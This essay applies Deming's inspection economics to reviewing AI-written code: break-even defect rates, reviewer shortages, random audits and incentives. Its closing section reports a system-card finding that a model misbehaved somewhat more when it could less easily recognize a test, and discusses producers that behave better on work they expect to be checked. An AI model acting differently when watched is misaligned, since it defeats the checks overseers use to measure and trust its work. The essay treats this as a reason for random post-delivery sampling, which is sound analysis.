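Treating k2 as unlimited for the worst defects, as the logarithmic formula does when a loss would take everything the owner has, lowers the break-even rate to zero. Any chance of such a defect, however small, then justifies any amount of checking. Suppose that one item in 100,000 has a severe defect and that each $10 review catches half of the defects that earlier reviews missed. If k2 is $10 million, the first three reviews are worth their cost. If k2 is $10 billion, the first 13 are. If k2 is unlimited,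 another review is always worth its cost, and the team has no basis for giving a database change more attention than a help page that has some tiny chance of causing the same disaster.

A very large but finite k2 at least gives the team a stopping point. The team can also withhold output it can't check well enough, or reduce the worst possible loss. If a backup reduces the $10 million loss to $100,000, the break-even rate with a $10 check rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The team could then justify stopping after about 30,000 clean checks, or 30 weeks of work.

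## Cheap output and too few reviewers

Deming's rule leaves out what an item costs to make. Suppose a code change costs $500 to write by hand and $5 with AI, while a check costs $50 and an escaped defect costs $2,000 either way. The break-even defect rate is 2.5% in both cases, because it depends only on the costs of a check and an escaped defect.

Cheap production increases the number of items and lowers the value of the least useful one. A team that pays $500 for each change won't knowingly order one worth less than that. If 10% of changes are defective and releasing one unread costs $200 on average, every change worth ordering is also worth releasing unread. If changes cost $5 each, the team can also afford to order one worth $60, but releasing it unread would lose $140 on average.

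AI output isn't always this cheap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By then each developer was proposing about 44 changes a month, so the tool cost roughly $19 per change, about the same as twenty minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

### The option of withholding

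Deming compared checking a part with using it unchecked. His factory needed the parts it had bought, so leaving them unused was not a realistic option. But a team with a thousand AI-written changes can decline to release some of them. Let v be the value of releasing an item, before subtracting any loss from defects.

| Decision | Average payoff per item |
|---|---|
| Review, then release | v − k1 |
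| Release unread | v − p·k2 |
| Withhold | 0 |

The first row assumes that reviewers catch every defect and that repairs cost almost nothing. If the team discards defective items instead of repairing them, the payoff is (1 − p)·v − k1. All three rows exclude the cost of production because the team has already paid it.

Withholding matters much more often when reviewers are scarce than when there are plenty, in which case it matters only for items worth less than both the cost of the check and the average loss from skipping it. Suppose the team receives 1,000 changes a week but can review only 200, with the costs and the 10% defect rate above. Each change is worth $120 in the first column of the next table and $300 in the second. In the third, it is worth $120, but automated tests have already reduced the defect rate to 2%.

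| Weekly policy | v = $120 | v = $300 | v = $120, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 200, withhold 800 | $14,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
| Read 200, release 800 unread | −$50,000 | $130,000 | $78,000 |
| Release all 1,000 unread | −$80,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Read all 1,000, if reviewers were available | $70,000 | $250,000 | $70,000 |

When a change is worth $120, the team should read 200 and withhold the other 800, because each unread change would lose $80 on average. When a change is worth $300, an unread change still earns $100 on average, so the team should release the other 800 unread. Reading them would be better still, but withholding them would give up $80,000 a week.

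In the first column, the team has paid $5 each for 800 changes that it never uses. Ordering only 200 would save that $4,000, unless the team can tell which changes are the most valuable. Suppose their values are spread evenly between $40 and $200, and the team can see each change's value by glancing at its description. Before production costs, ordering 1,000 and reading the best 200 earns $26,800 instead of $14,000, a gain of $12,800 for an extra $4,000 in production. Ordering 10,000 would earn only about $29,700, less than the $50,000 needed to produce them.

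### Which items to read first

In the $300 case, reading one more change would save $200 and cost $50, for a net gain of $150. A reviewer who spends an hour on one change gives up that $150 on another, so the effective cost of a review is $200 and the effective break-even rate is $200/$2,000, or 10%. That is also the actual defect rate, so if all the changes look alike, it doesn't matter which 200 the team reads.

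When the changes differ, the order in which they are checked matters a lot. In the next example, a check still costs $50, and each change is worth more than the average loss from releasing it unread.

| Kind of change | Number | Average loss if unread | Gain from reading one | Number to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | $500 | $450 | 100 |
| Ordinary features | 500 | $200 | $150 | 100 |
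| Help text | 400 | $10 | −$40 | 0 |

The team reads the items with the largest p·k2 − k1 first. Reading in this order saves $60,000 a week, compared with $20,800 for reading 200 changes at random. The team reads a random fifth of the ordinary features only because it can't read them all. Deming's rule excludes this kind of partial review.

The ranking needs two adjustments. If some reviews take longer than others, the team should compare the gain per hour, so a half-hour review that saves $100 comes before a two-hour review that saves $300. If the team would otherwise withhold an item, reviewing it gains only v − k1, so the most dangerous item is not always the best one to review. An experimental feature worth $120 might cause an average loss of $1,000 if the team released it unread, but reading it gains just $70, because the team could avoid the loss by withholding it.

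This shortage is also a reason to hire. If another review is worth $200 and costs $50, the team should keep adding reviewers until they can read all the payments and features. A new reviewer may need months to learn the product, and experienced ones may become more expensive as companies compete for them. But even at $150 a review, the break-even rate would be 7.5%, and reviewing the ordinary features would still save money. If a company stays short of reviewers for years, it has either failed to find them at that price or decided that escaped defects cost less than it claims.

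### Twice the output and the same share of reverts

The company in He and colleagues' study faced this shortage after its chief technology officer asked engineers, in June 2025, to double their output with AI within twelve months. The average number of proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise AI caused, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is an increase of 46%. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

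Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The company covered the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Changes that did get a careful human reading had to wait longer for it. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company withheld these changes while they waited, so one effect of its reviewer shortage was delay.

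The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which makes a brief check less informative. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model a reviewer who can check only a few of the claims in an AI-written document and then has to approve or reject the whole. Suppose each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false and the reviewer checks five, all of which are right. The probability that the whole document is correct is then 95% if it has ten claims, but only 64% if it has fifty. A team that keeps the time per review constant as the items grow therefore gets less protection from each review.

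Despite all this, the share of changes that were reverts of earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes. Within a week, an AI-written change was about 5 percentage points more likely than other changes to be followed by a bug fix from the same author in the same part of the code base. It was also about 5 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, so these authors were mainly doing more work of both kinds. The researchers estimate the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

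These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. If the company had started releasing many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would have reverted them within days. But engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and choose to undo it instead of patching it. Revert counts therefore leave out security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that works but will be hard to modify next year. They also don't measure k2, since reverting a change that misspelled a button label counts the same as reverting one that took the service down.

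The share of reverts can also stay almost flat while lighter review loses money. Suppose a company with the costs above stops reading 210 of every 1,000 changes, as many as the fall from 89% to 68% implies. If 10% of changes are defective and reviewers used to catch 40% of the defects, about eight more defects escape. The company saves $10,500 in reviews and loses $16,800 to defects. If one escaped defect in ten leads to a revert, the share of reverts rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. With a 5% defect rate, the company would lose only $8,400 to defects, so lighter review would save money overall. The revert figures would look much the same in both cases, so the company would have to read a random sample of its unread changes to learn whether lighter review was saving money.

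Public projects show a similar decline in human review. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 code repositories belonging to organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For people running fleets of coding agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. These developers were therefore already getting less review than others before they used the agents.

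### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, to keep undetected AI users out of the comparison group. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

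| Measure | Autocomplete tools | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for merging) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

Including the effect of autonomous agents, the cumulative increase was about 180% for commits and 50% for projects worked on. Releases rose by about 30%, a figure that excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves. Some of the increase may reflect developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias with Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits, so the bias could explain only a small part of the effect.

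They attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. The parameters that best fit the autocomplete data imply that even unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by at most 59%. Newer agents have already exceeded this limit, with 187% more files changed, because they also do some of the work at later stages. Human effort may therefore limit output less in the future than the autocomplete figures suggest.

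The data don't show that review is the obstacle. A release can contain any number of changes, so developers could ship all their extra code in 30% more releases. Testing, design and deciding what users want also come before a release. Some of the missing releases may reflect good judgment, if developers tried out ideas that were easy to build and withheld the poor ones. The model can't distinguish these explanations because Demirer and colleagues assume that AI output is worth nothing until a person reviews it.

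Demirer and colleagues' figures for app stores give some evidence that each additional item is worth less. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from about 5,000 a month, while their total downloads fell, continuing an earlier decline. More of the new apps also failed to find even a small audience. Demirer and colleagues note that good apps may be taking longer to find users among so many new ones. An app with few users can also be very valuable to them, but there is little sign of that in the totals so far.

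If review and release limit a company's output, it should move people to those tasks. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and shift resources toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. But if the extra items are worth little, the company may do better to produce fewer of them.

### Reading everything and reading nothing

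Some software teams no longer have people read code. StrongDM, a company that makes security software, set up a team in July 2025 to build software entirely with agents. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the chief technology officer's account of the project. The team writes specifications and scenarios describing what the software should do, and agents then write code and run automated tests until the results are satisfactory. People work only on defining the software's purpose and correcting the system that produces it.

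The economic case for this policy is that a test, once written, can check every later change for almost nothing, while a person has to read each change separately. If a set of tests costs $2,000 to write and runs on 1,000 changes, it costs $2 a change, compared with $50 for a reading. In the last column of the policy table, where tests have reduced the defect rate to 2%, releasing everything unread earns $80,000 a week and reading everything earns $70,000. Each reading then costs $50 and prevents an average loss of $40, so under Deming's rule people should stop reading the code. Their time is better spent on the scenarios, since one good scenario can prevent the same fault in hundreds of changes.

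This depends on the tests removing at least three-quarters of the defects, which would cut the defect rate from 10% to the break-even rate of 2.5%. Ordinary tests may not be enough. In the study of AI-written fixes for Django, 17% of the fixes that passed a standard set of tests failed a stricter set. StrongDM's team also spends heavily on its alternative to reading. McCarthy suggests that a software factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. That amount would pay for twenty human reviews at $50 each.

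Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration of the team's work, connects it with the "Dark Factory", the writer Dan Shapiro's name for teams in which nobody looks at the code. The term comes from factories that robots run with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a team building security infrastructure has come to treat human review as an obstacle. Its main concern is that law and regulation rely on some person being responsible for what software does, and are not ready for code that nobody has read.

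Skipping human review is hard to justify for security software because an escaped defect can cost so much. If an escaped defect costs $200,000 (k2) and a check costs $50, the break-even rate is one defect in 4,000 changes. A team would need about 12,000 checks with no defects to be reasonably sure that it was below that rate, and a rule against human review prevents those checks. Failures in use and fresh test scenarios provide some evidence, but a hidden security flaw may cause no failure until an attacker finds it. The team could have people read a small random sample and still keep nearly all of the savings.

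Teams at the other extreme require a person to read every AI-written change before release, so they withhold whatever nobody has time to read. This policy is the best available in the first column of the table, where it earns $14,000 a week and any policy that releases unread changes loses at least $50,000. It also protects a team that doesn't know its defect rate, since a change that stays in the queue can't hurt a customer. When a released change fails, somebody already knows how it works and can start repairing it.

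The policy is expensive when most changes are valuable and fairly safe. In the second column, it gives up $80,000 a week by withholding changes that would earn $100 each if released unread. It also works only if reviewers read the changes. In He and colleagues' company, about half of all changes received a human approval without any comment. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but a rule that every change needs an approval can also be met by clicking a button to clear the queue. A team that can read only 200 changes properly but insists on 1,000 approvals is in effect releasing most of them unread, while still spending time on approvals that make every change look reviewed.

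He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how much code people read and how closely, and tracking the code nobody reads. This advice fits the ranking by p·k2 − k1 well. A company could require full reading for payments, leave help text to automated tests, and use its remaining reviewer-hours on the changes that rank next.

### Is checking the bottleneck?

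Some economists think the shortage of reviewers will limit the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. In their model, AI does a task if that costs less than a human wage, and people verify the result if that costs less than a verification budget. Tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone". As AI improves, more tasks enter this zone, so output grows while the value people get from it stays "strictly capped" by their capacity to verify.

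*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery by AI, reaches a similar result for a research program that verifies every candidate it generates. With a fixed budget, the number of candidates is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and verifying one. If generating a candidate costs $5 and verifying it costs $50, halving the generation cost raises the number of candidates by about 5%, while halving the verification cost raises it by 83%.

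Both results depend on treating unverified output as worthless. Suppose the software team, whose example doesn't make that assumption, produces 10,000 changes a week instead of 1,000 and still has reviewers for only 200. If each change is worth $120, the extra changes add nothing and the payoff before production costs stays at $14,000, as Catalini and colleagues would predict. If each is worth $300, the payoff rises from $130,000 to $1,030,000, nearly all of it from changes that nobody reviews. Verification therefore caps the value of output only when v is below p·k2.

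Catalini and colleagues count only verified AI work as productive. This modeling choice gives odd results for low-stakes work. For example, a help-text change might be worth $20, cost $5 to check, and cause an average loss of $1 if released unread. They describe the variable B both as the most anyone would pay for safety and as the economic value of the task. If B is the most anyone would pay for safety, it is $1, so the change is unverifiable and contributes nothing, although releasing it unread earns $19 on average. If B is the task's economic value, it is $20, so the change belongs in the safe zone, although checking it would waste $4. Neither definition identifies the best policy, which is to release the change unread.

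They also make the cost of verification proportional to how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy succeeded, so they treat the strategy as extremely expensive to verify, even if an expert can read it in an afternoon, because the expert remains liable the whole time. A long delay makes the expert's detection rate hard to measure and the defect rate slow to learn, but it doesn't make the reading more expensive. The expert's possible liability is part of k2, and including it in the price of a check makes checking look too expensive in the cases where catching a defect early would be worth the most.

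Checking can be worthwhile even when it costs far more than production. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about a tenth of a cent, while an AI agent needed more than 20 cents to fact-check it. The check cost over 200 times as much as the article, but 20 cents is still very little. If a false article did $10 of harm, checking would pay whenever more than about 2% of articles were false. At 20 cents each, checking product descriptions would not pay if an error cost only a dime.

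Catalini and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies will release too much unverified work because other people bear part of the loss. In the example where each change is worth $120, an unread change causes an average loss of $200. The team's decision depends on how much of that loss it has to pay.

| Share of the loss the team pays | What the team does | Result of each unread change for everyone |
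|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Reads none, releases all | −$80 |
| 25% to 60% | Reads 200, releases 800 | −$80 |
| Over 60% | Reads 200, withholds 800 | None released |

In the top row, hiring reviewers wouldn't help, because a $50 check would save the team less than $50 and it wouldn't read any changes even with a reviewer for each one. Catalini and colleagues suggest strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the team pay more of the loss and so give it a reason to check changes or withhold them. These measures also work in the middle row, where the team has too few reviewers and no reason to hold back changes it can't read.

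Releasing unread work can also shift the cost of checking to its users. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, a 2026 paper on scientific publishing, points out that every later reader who wants to rely on a result has to verify it again. If 30 readers each spend $50 checking an AI-written report, they spend $1,500 on work its producer could have done once for $50. The producer saves money by skipping the check even when very few reports contain a defect and no reader suffers a loss from one.

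## When checking changes the producer

Deming's rule compares checking everything with checking nothing at the same defect rate, p. That makes sense for a damaged stamping die, which makes bad parts whether or not anyone inspects them. But a contractor who knows nobody will check the work may take less care, and p then depends on the share of items the buyer checks.

### The threat of a check

Suppose a producer saves g on each item by working carelessly and loses F whenever a check exposes the carelessness. If the buyer checks a random share f of the items, carelessness costs the producer f·F per item on average. A producer who wants to make money will therefore take care if

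f ≥ g/F

If g is $10 and F is $200, a 5% random check is enough.

In an invented example, the software team buys its AI-written changes from an outside contractor. Testing a change properly costs the contractor $10, and a reviewer can tell whether the contractor has done so. Defects occur in 1% of tested changes and 10% of untested ones. A review still costs $30 and an escaped defect $1,000.

| Share checked | Contractor's choice | Defect rate | Team's average cost per change |
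|---|---|---|---|
| None | Skips the tests | 10% | $100.00 |
| 4% | Skips the tests | 10% | $97.20 |
| 5% | Tests | 1% | $11.00 |
| 20% | Tests | 1% | $14.00 |
| All | Tests | 1% | $30.00 |

The cost is still a straight line on each side of 5%, as in Deming's derivation. But it drops by more than $85 at the point where the contractor starts testing, and the cheapest policy is at the bottom of that drop. If the contractor adds the $10 for testing to its price, the 5% check costs $21 in all, compared with $40 for full review. A team that is unsure of g or F should check a little more than it thinks necessary, because going from 5% to 6% adds 20 cents per change, while going down to 4% adds $86.

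The break-even rate still matters, but the team has to compare it with the defect rate of careful work. If 5% of tested changes were defective, checking 5% of them would cost $49 a change, and full review would again be cheapest, at $30. Care also has to save more than it costs. Tests that cut the defect rate only from 1% to 0.5% would cost $10 and prevent only $5 in losses.

I. D. Hill, the statistician who described the twenty machines, drew attention to this second effect in *The Economic Incentive Provided by Sampling Inspection* (1960). Hill distinguished inspection's curative side, the removal of defects from the goods at hand, from its incentive side, and suggested how a theory of sampling might include both. In the contractor example, Deming's formula includes the $3.50 per change that a 5% check saves by catching defects, but not the further $85.50 the check saves by changing what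 the contractor does.

Deming knew of the argument, because he cited Hill's article in a footnote to his complaint that MIL-STD-105D seemed to have no purpose except to cost suppliers money. That purpose is less foolish than he made it sound. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, explains that a supplier will want to keep its defect rate below the agreed level to avoid rejected batches. Under Dodge and Romig's plan for batches of 1,000, the chance that inspectors have to test the remaining 830 items is about 4% at the usual quality and 90% when 3% of the batch is defective. If the supplier pays $1 for each extra test, letting quality slip to 3% raises its average bill from $35 to $747 a batch, so it gains by spending up to 71 cents an item to prevent the slip. Dodge's continuous plan has a similar effect if the producer pays for the return to full checking after each defect.

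Spot checks can give a supplier a reason to improve even when Mood's theorem applies. The supplier loses money when the sample is bad, whether or not the sample gives any information about the rest of the batch.

### Defects are weak proof of carelessness

The 5% figure depends on a reviewer being able to see the carelessness itself. Usually the reviewer sees only a defect, and careful producers make those too. Let p1 be the defect rate of careless work, p0 that of careful work, and d the reviewer's detection rate. If the producer pays F for each defect found, it will take care when

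f ≥ g / [d·(p1 − p0)·F]

For the contractor, this raises the necessary share from 5% to 56%, even with perfect reviewers. If reviewers catch only half of the defects, the formula gives 111%, so even reading everything would not be enough, and the team would have to raise the penalty. At $2,000 a defect, checking 6% is enough if reviewers are perfect, and 11% if they catch half.

The same formula applies to lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs. A lawyer saves about $35 by not looking up a citation. If the model fabricates 6.57% of its citations and each fake a court notices costs the lawyer $4,790, as in *Couvrette*, checking saves money when courts notice at least 11% of fakes. If each costs only $500, checking loses money even when courts notice every fake. If the model fabricates only 1.23% of its citations, courts would have to notice 59% of fakes for checking to save money at the $4,790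 figure, so a model that produces fewer fakes also gives the lawyer less reason to look for them.

### A promise to keep checking

If the 5% check works, the contractor's defect rate is 1%, below the break-even rate of 3%. A team that applied Deming's rule would then stop checking. The contractor would notice and stop testing, the defect rate would rise to 10%, and the team would have to start reading everything.

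In the standard game-theory solution, where neither side can commit in advance, the contractor skips the tests on a random 22% of changes and the team checks 5%. The average defect rate is exactly 3%, and the team pays $30 a change, no better than with full review. If the team can commit in advance to checking 5%, it pays $11 a change. The team should therefore write the check into the contract and keep doing it even when reviewers have found almost nothing for months.

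In Deming's television case, the manufacturer found only one or two bad circuits in ten thousand while it was testing all of them, and the supplier may have known about the tests. If the tests helped keep quality high, the defect rate would have risen once they stopped. Deming's advice was probably still right, because the rate would have had to rise 67-fold before full testing was worth its cost. Randomly testing one circuit in a hundred would also have kept some of the threat of detection.

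### Random audits in economics

Economists have studied the same problem with criminals, borrowers and taxpayers instead of suppliers. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He then looked for the enforcement policy with the lowest total cost, counting the harm from offenses and the cost of catching and punishing offenders.

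If offenders care only about their average gain, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offenses unchanged. Policing then costs less, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and punish them very severely. If the penalty were $20,000, a reviewer would need to check only one in 2,000 changes from the contractor whose carelessness is visible on review.

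Becker also gave reasons not to go this far. In crime figures from American states, offenders seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory means they like taking risks. The cheapest policy for such offenders includes a real chance of being caught. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh. In the software team's case, a small contractor may be unable to pay $20,000, and the team will learn next to nothing about the defect rate if it reads only one change every two weeks.

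*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one party knows its own income and the other can verify it only at a cost. Townsend first considered contracts in which income determines with certainty whether a check takes place. The best of these has a fixed payment and no check when income is high, and a check only when it is low. It resembles an ordinary loan, where outsiders examine the accounts only if the borrower goes bankrupt, or insurance with a deductible. Townsend then showed that checking at random can leave both parties better off, and called this a major criticism of the non-random scheme.

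Spot checks can deter false insurance claims for less than full review would cost. Suppose a false claim pays $1,000 if it goes undetected and costs the claimant $4,000 if it is caught, and each investigation costs the insurer $200. If the insurer investigates one claim in five, a liar gains $1,000 four times for each time he loses $4,000, so lying gains him nothing on average. The investigations cost an average of $40 per claim, compared with $200 if the insurer investigated every one.

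Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the argument in 1989 to a government that redistributes income and must pay to find out what a taxpayer earned. They showed that, in very general circumstances, the best policy includes some random audits and a reward for audited taxpayers who are found to have told the truth. The reward is useful when a buyer can't impose a large penalty. If the software team can only withhold $100 from the contractor for skipping the tests, it has to check 10% of the changes. If it also pays a $100 bonus for each checked change that the contractor has tested, the difference between passing and failing is $200 again, and checking 5% is enough. The bonus costs the team an average of $5 a change, which it may be able to recover through a lower basic price.

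These theoretical results assume that people know the odds of inspection and respond to them. They show that inspecting a random fraction can be the cheapest policy when the producer chooses how careful to be, but they don't show how strongly a particular supplier will respond.

### When checks make people less careful

Most of Deming's own stories suggest the opposite. An inspector told him about a critical part that needed five signatures. Whoever came first inspected it, and the others signed without checking because they assumed the first had done the job. A printing company had every proof read eleven times and still received constant complaints about errors, because each reader relied on the other ten. Deming concluded that inspecting everything twice, as firms usually do it, is less reliable than inspecting it once.

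Producers can rely on inspectors in the same way. Suppose the software team's engineers submit changes with a 2% defect rate when nobody else will read them, and 6% when they know a reviewer will. If reviewers catch half of the defects, full review costs $60 a change, $30 for the reading and $30 for the defects that still get through. No review costs $20. A manager who measured the defect rate during full review would see 6% and calculate that no review would also cost $60 a change, so the two policies would look equally good. To find the real difference, the manager would have to stop reviewing some of the work for a while and measure the new defect rate.

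Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. A brewer told Deming that he had no trouble with cans, because the supplier replaced any defective delivery free of charge. The supplier lost very little, while the brewer still paid for the stoppages on his production line and, through the price, for the bad cans. In the television factory, the engineer showed each production group a screen listing the faults it had made the day before. Deming called this useless and demoralizing, since it didn't help anybody do better. If a worker can't prevent a fault, extra care doesn't change the defect rate, so p1 − p0 in the formula is zero and no amount of checking is enough.

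### What inspectors learn

The third of Deming's fourteen points for managers is to stop depending on mass inspection to achieve quality, because routine full inspection amounts to planning for defects. By the time an inspector sees the product, its quality is already fixed. Deming quoted Harold Dodge's remark that nobody can inspect quality into a product. But he described inspecting small samples for control charts as professional work. Small samples leave the supplier's and customer's inspectors enough time to compare instruments and agree on what counts as a defect.

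In his memorandum on the coated rods, Deming concluded that full inspection was cheaper for the time being and advised the company to use the results. He recommended one chart for all defects together and another for the most common kind, with a point for each batch. He also suggested that the company and its supplier exchange charts, perhaps monthly.

The information from a check adds to its value. If each defect a reviewer finds leads to a correction that prevents R in later losses, the break-even rate falls from k1/k2 to k1/(k2 + R). With the software team's costs and an R of $1,000, it falls from 3% to 1.5%.

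But R is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose a model mishandles time zones in 1% of the team's changes. Reviewers read an average of 100 changes, at a cost of $3,000, to find the first case. Correcting the model's instructions then prevents ten defects a week, worth $10,000. Reading the next hundred changes can't produce that gain again. A team with a new process may therefore do best to read a lot at first and much less later. Over the whole period, this is neither of Deming's extremes, but it is very close to what he advised.

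Deming could carry his preference for process improvement too far. A state office that prepared car titles was making errors in names, addresses and serial numbers that cost the state $1 million a year. The supervisor had found a $10,000 program that would flag inconsistent entries as the typists made them. Deming thought it better to redesign the forms and train the typists first, and to buy the program once they no longer needed it. That is hard to defend by his own principle of minimum total cost. The program would pay for itself within a year if it prevented 1% of the losses, and the office could have improved the forms as well.

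### Factories that never stopped inspecting

Deming expected full inspection to be temporary, and Papadakis's 1985 cases are the main evidence that some companies can never stop it. Papadakis did not object to the rule, which his factories were already following. He had also managed quality control research at Ford, and Deming quotes a Ford executive, James Bakken, with approval, so Papadakis was hardly new to this way of thinking. His few examples show that the problem existed but can't establish how common it was.

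The coated rods suggest one reason a company might keep inspecting every piece instead of reducing defects. Full inspection costs 7.07 cents a rod. If the supplier got down to one bad rod in 300, the company could stop inspecting and would lose 5 cents a rod to ruined pieces. At 20,000 rods a week, it would save about $21,500 a year. At one bad rod in 500, it would save about $42,000. But a few months of an engineer's time and some new equipment could easily cost more. The company expected to double its production soon, which would double the savings. A smaller company with the same defect rate might sensibly inspect every rod indefinitely.

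Stephen Vardeman, who later helped prove the general all-or-none result, defended inspection in a 1986 article, "The Legitimate Role of Inspection in Modern SQC" (statistical quality control). Deming's own exceptions partly support this position. He accepted that makers of complex integrated circuits have to sort the good ones from the bad, and that banks and insurance companies have to check their paperwork, because mistakes there are unavoidable but intolerable. In his 1982 book he also supported inspecting safety-critical parts, and testing new or changed parts for six months to collect data.

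The remaining disagreement is mostly about how fast processes improve. If a company can halve its defect rate every year, full inspection soon becomes wasteful. If the rate has been stuck above the break-even point for ten years, a manager who cuts inspectors in the hope of better quality will only let more defects through.

### Who responds when the producer is an AI

A fine doesn't deter a coding model the way it deters a contractor, but the people and companies around the model can still lose money. An engineer who submits AI-written changes under their own name also risks their reputation, as does a lawyer who signs a brief. Random checks can make such people read the output more carefully before they pass it on. The contractor example applies to them too, except that g is now the time saved by not reading.

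The model's supplier is harder to deter. Suppose a vendor could save $1 million by testing less before a release, and each customer who noticed the decline in quality would cancel a $200,000 contract. One customer's checks would not change the vendor's decision. If each customer has a 50% chance of noticing, the expected losses cancel out the saving only when the vendor has at least ten such customers. Many customers check very little and rely on others to complain, like the readers at the printing company. Shared records of defects would help, because one customer's discovery could then cost the vendor several contracts.

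Learning carries over better, because a correction to a prompt applies at once to every later item, which training could not achieve with a room full of typists. A team can also turn each defect it finds into an automated test and run it on all later output, including that of the next model version. The evidence that these measures would prevent many defects is indirect. Kordonsky and colleagues found that coding models often repeat the same flaw when they build the same feature, so one correction could prevent many later defects. But the flaws repeated less when the researchers reworded the request, which suggests that editing a prompt may sometimes replace one flaw with another.

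Feedback also changes which defects remain. Suppose that 4% of a model's changes have an obvious fault, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and another 2% have a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. The team records a defect rate of 3.4%, and full review is just worth its cost. The team then uses its findings to correct the model's instructions, or the vendor uses them in training, and the obvious faults disappear. The recorded rate falls to 0.2%, but the true rate falls only from 6% to 2%.

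The team is right to stop reading every change, since its reviewers would now catch very little. But it will expect escaped defects to cost $2 a change when they actually cost $20. The old detection rate becomes a worse guide to the remaining defects as the feedback works better.

### Models that recognize a test

Random checks deter a contractor only if the contractor can't tell which items the team will read, and a sample gives a reliable estimate only under the same condition. Suppose the team reads one change in ten, and the producer's work is 1% defective in that tenth and 10% defective everywhere else. The reviewers report 1%, while the true average is 9.1%. The team thinks it is paying $12 a change, including the reading, but it is paying $93. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias if the producer could still tell which changes would be read.

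A human contractor who behaved differently in the two settings would be dishonest. An AI model can behave differently without any such motive, and developers have begun to look for the difference. Anthropic reported on this in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published assessment of the model's abilities and risks. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, when the company made the model less able to recognize that it was being tested, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Other results hardly changed.

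Anthropic inferred that the model might be somewhat more likely to help with misuse in real use than its tests suggested. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that the model may recognize misuse partly by noticing that a request looks artificial, in which case it would do the same outside a test.

The finding shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether the situation looks like a test, though it concerns harmful requests and is not evidence that models write worse code when nobody is looking. A team that estimates its defect rate from standard test questions could therefore be misled. A random sample of finished work is much safer if the team chooses it after delivery, because nothing marked those changes for review while they were being written. This protection is weaker when a team always reads payments code and never reads help text. Anyone, or any model, with access to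 that policy can predict which work will go unread, so a few random checks of the help text are worthwhile even though Deming's rule would exclude them.
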